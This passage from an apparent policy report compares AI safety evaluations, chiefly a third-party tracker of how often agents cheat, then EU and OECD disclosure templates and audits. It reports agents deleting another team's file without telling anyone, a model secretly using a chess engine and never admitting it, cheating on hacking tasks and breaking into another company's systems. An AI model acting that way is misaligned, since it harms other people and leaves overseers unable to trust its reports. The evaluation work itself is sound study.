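None of these schemes lets a reader compare test results, because the developers choose their own tests. Readers can compare results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on competing models and publishes the scores. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

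Each of 20 models faced the same 25 scenarios, spread over 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The results include:

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
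| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Readers can compare these numbers directly, which no set of system cards allows. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to sampling error. Smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might cheat almost as often as Gemini 4 Neon or hardly more often than Astra.

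The scores also depend on what the tester counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game was a test of its ability. Astra used a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, in all 20 games and never admitted it. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used no engine in the next five games. Hoang argues that the original instruction was ambiguous and that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability.

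Other testers use their own definitions and ways of detecting cheating. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the scope of the task. The institute uses an AI monitor to find cases and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a hacking benchmark. These two figures don't show that cheating became more common, because the first covers only successful runs and the models and audit methods differed. Gray Swan's rates can be compared with each other, but not with either of these figures.

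A shared test also covers only the dangers its author chose to include. Google's newest models are among the strongest on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's do better on tests of cheating. Anyone combining such results into a single safety ranking would have to decide how much each danger matters.

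A low rate also doesn't mean that a company is safe. A firm that gave Astra 1,000 similar tasks a day could still expect about eight cases of cheating daily, and the average doesn't distinguish a deleted file from a break-in at another company. The cheating test doesn't show whether a model could help to make a weapon. Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but a model that refuses every such request might still have the knowledge. The tracker also can't cover models that a developer uses only internally, or show whether the developer's reasons for releasing a model were sound, so readers need a model report to answer those questions.

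Readers have to trust Gray Swan too. It keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A regulator could reduce both problems by having a second group inspect the items in confidence and rerun some of them.

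### Standard phrases and missing boxes

Critics of templates object that companies' lawyers soon find wording that satisfies a form and reuse it forever. The EU summaries contain examples of this. Blankvoort and colleagues found that in the summary for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft responded to a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." This doesn't answer the question, and Microsoft could have written it about any model. The AI Accountability Lab also found that Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did.

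But these phrases appeared in free text, and Microsoft couldn't have given the same answer in a yes-or-no box. The OECD's questionnaire had far fewer fixed fields than the EU template, and companies still filled it with general statements about their policies. Blankvoort and colleagues concluded that the EU template should have more structured questions, because the answers in its narrative fields varied too much in form to assess consistently. The evidence therefore suggests that loosely worded questions are the main source of empty answers, with or without a template.

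A stronger objection is that boxes hide whatever doesn't fit them. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 from an earlier model, but its summary didn't give that model's details. Blankvoort and colleagues want a field that states whether a model is new or modified and links to the summary of the model it came from. Fixed ranges also hide differences. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future objects that the AI Office replaced the precise figures Open Future had proposed with broad ranges, although the template does use Open Future's categories of data sources. A form for reporting safety tests may cover only the risks its writers had in mind. One written in 2024 might easily have had no place to report that agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

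A space for explanations helps when developers have something to add. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, used the template's optional comments field to report that its training data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages. No other field would have revealed that. A risk template could, for example, require developers to explain why a field doesn't apply or to name their most serious finding that no other field covers. Developers could still reply with stock phrases, so the template should specify what an answer must contain at minimum, as STREAM does.

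Regular revision would let a regulator add missing fields and remove ones that draw useless answers from developers. The Commission has said it may review the training template in light of technical developments and experience. But every revision makes comparison over time harder. After the transparency index's indicators changed in 2025, nobody could say exactly how much of the fall in the average came from the changed indicators and how much from less openness. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by keeping a small core of fields unchanged and, for one year, collecting both the old and new versions of any other field it revises.

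Auditing a sample of answers could catch some that are specific but wrong. Suppose a form has 100 fields and an official checks ten at random against the developer's records. If 20 of the answers are wrong, the official will find at least one of them about nine times in ten. If only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is 10%. Random checks are good at exposing careless reporting but poor at catching a single false answer, which might be the one that determines whether a model is safe to release. The official should always check the score, the threshold and the date the developer set the threshold, and pick the other fields at random.

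There is less evidence for these remedies than for the problems. The Gujarat pollution audits included repeat checks, but the experiment can't show how much those checks achieved on their own. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of their OECD reports an outsider has audited, who the auditor was and what they found, but those statements would only show how much checking already happens.

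Criticism without legal power seems to achieve little. Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four developers with official summaries to discuss their findings, but only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied by the time they wrote up the study. It confirmed the problems and said it would take them into account in its next summary. Its summary for a later version of the model got a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the original.
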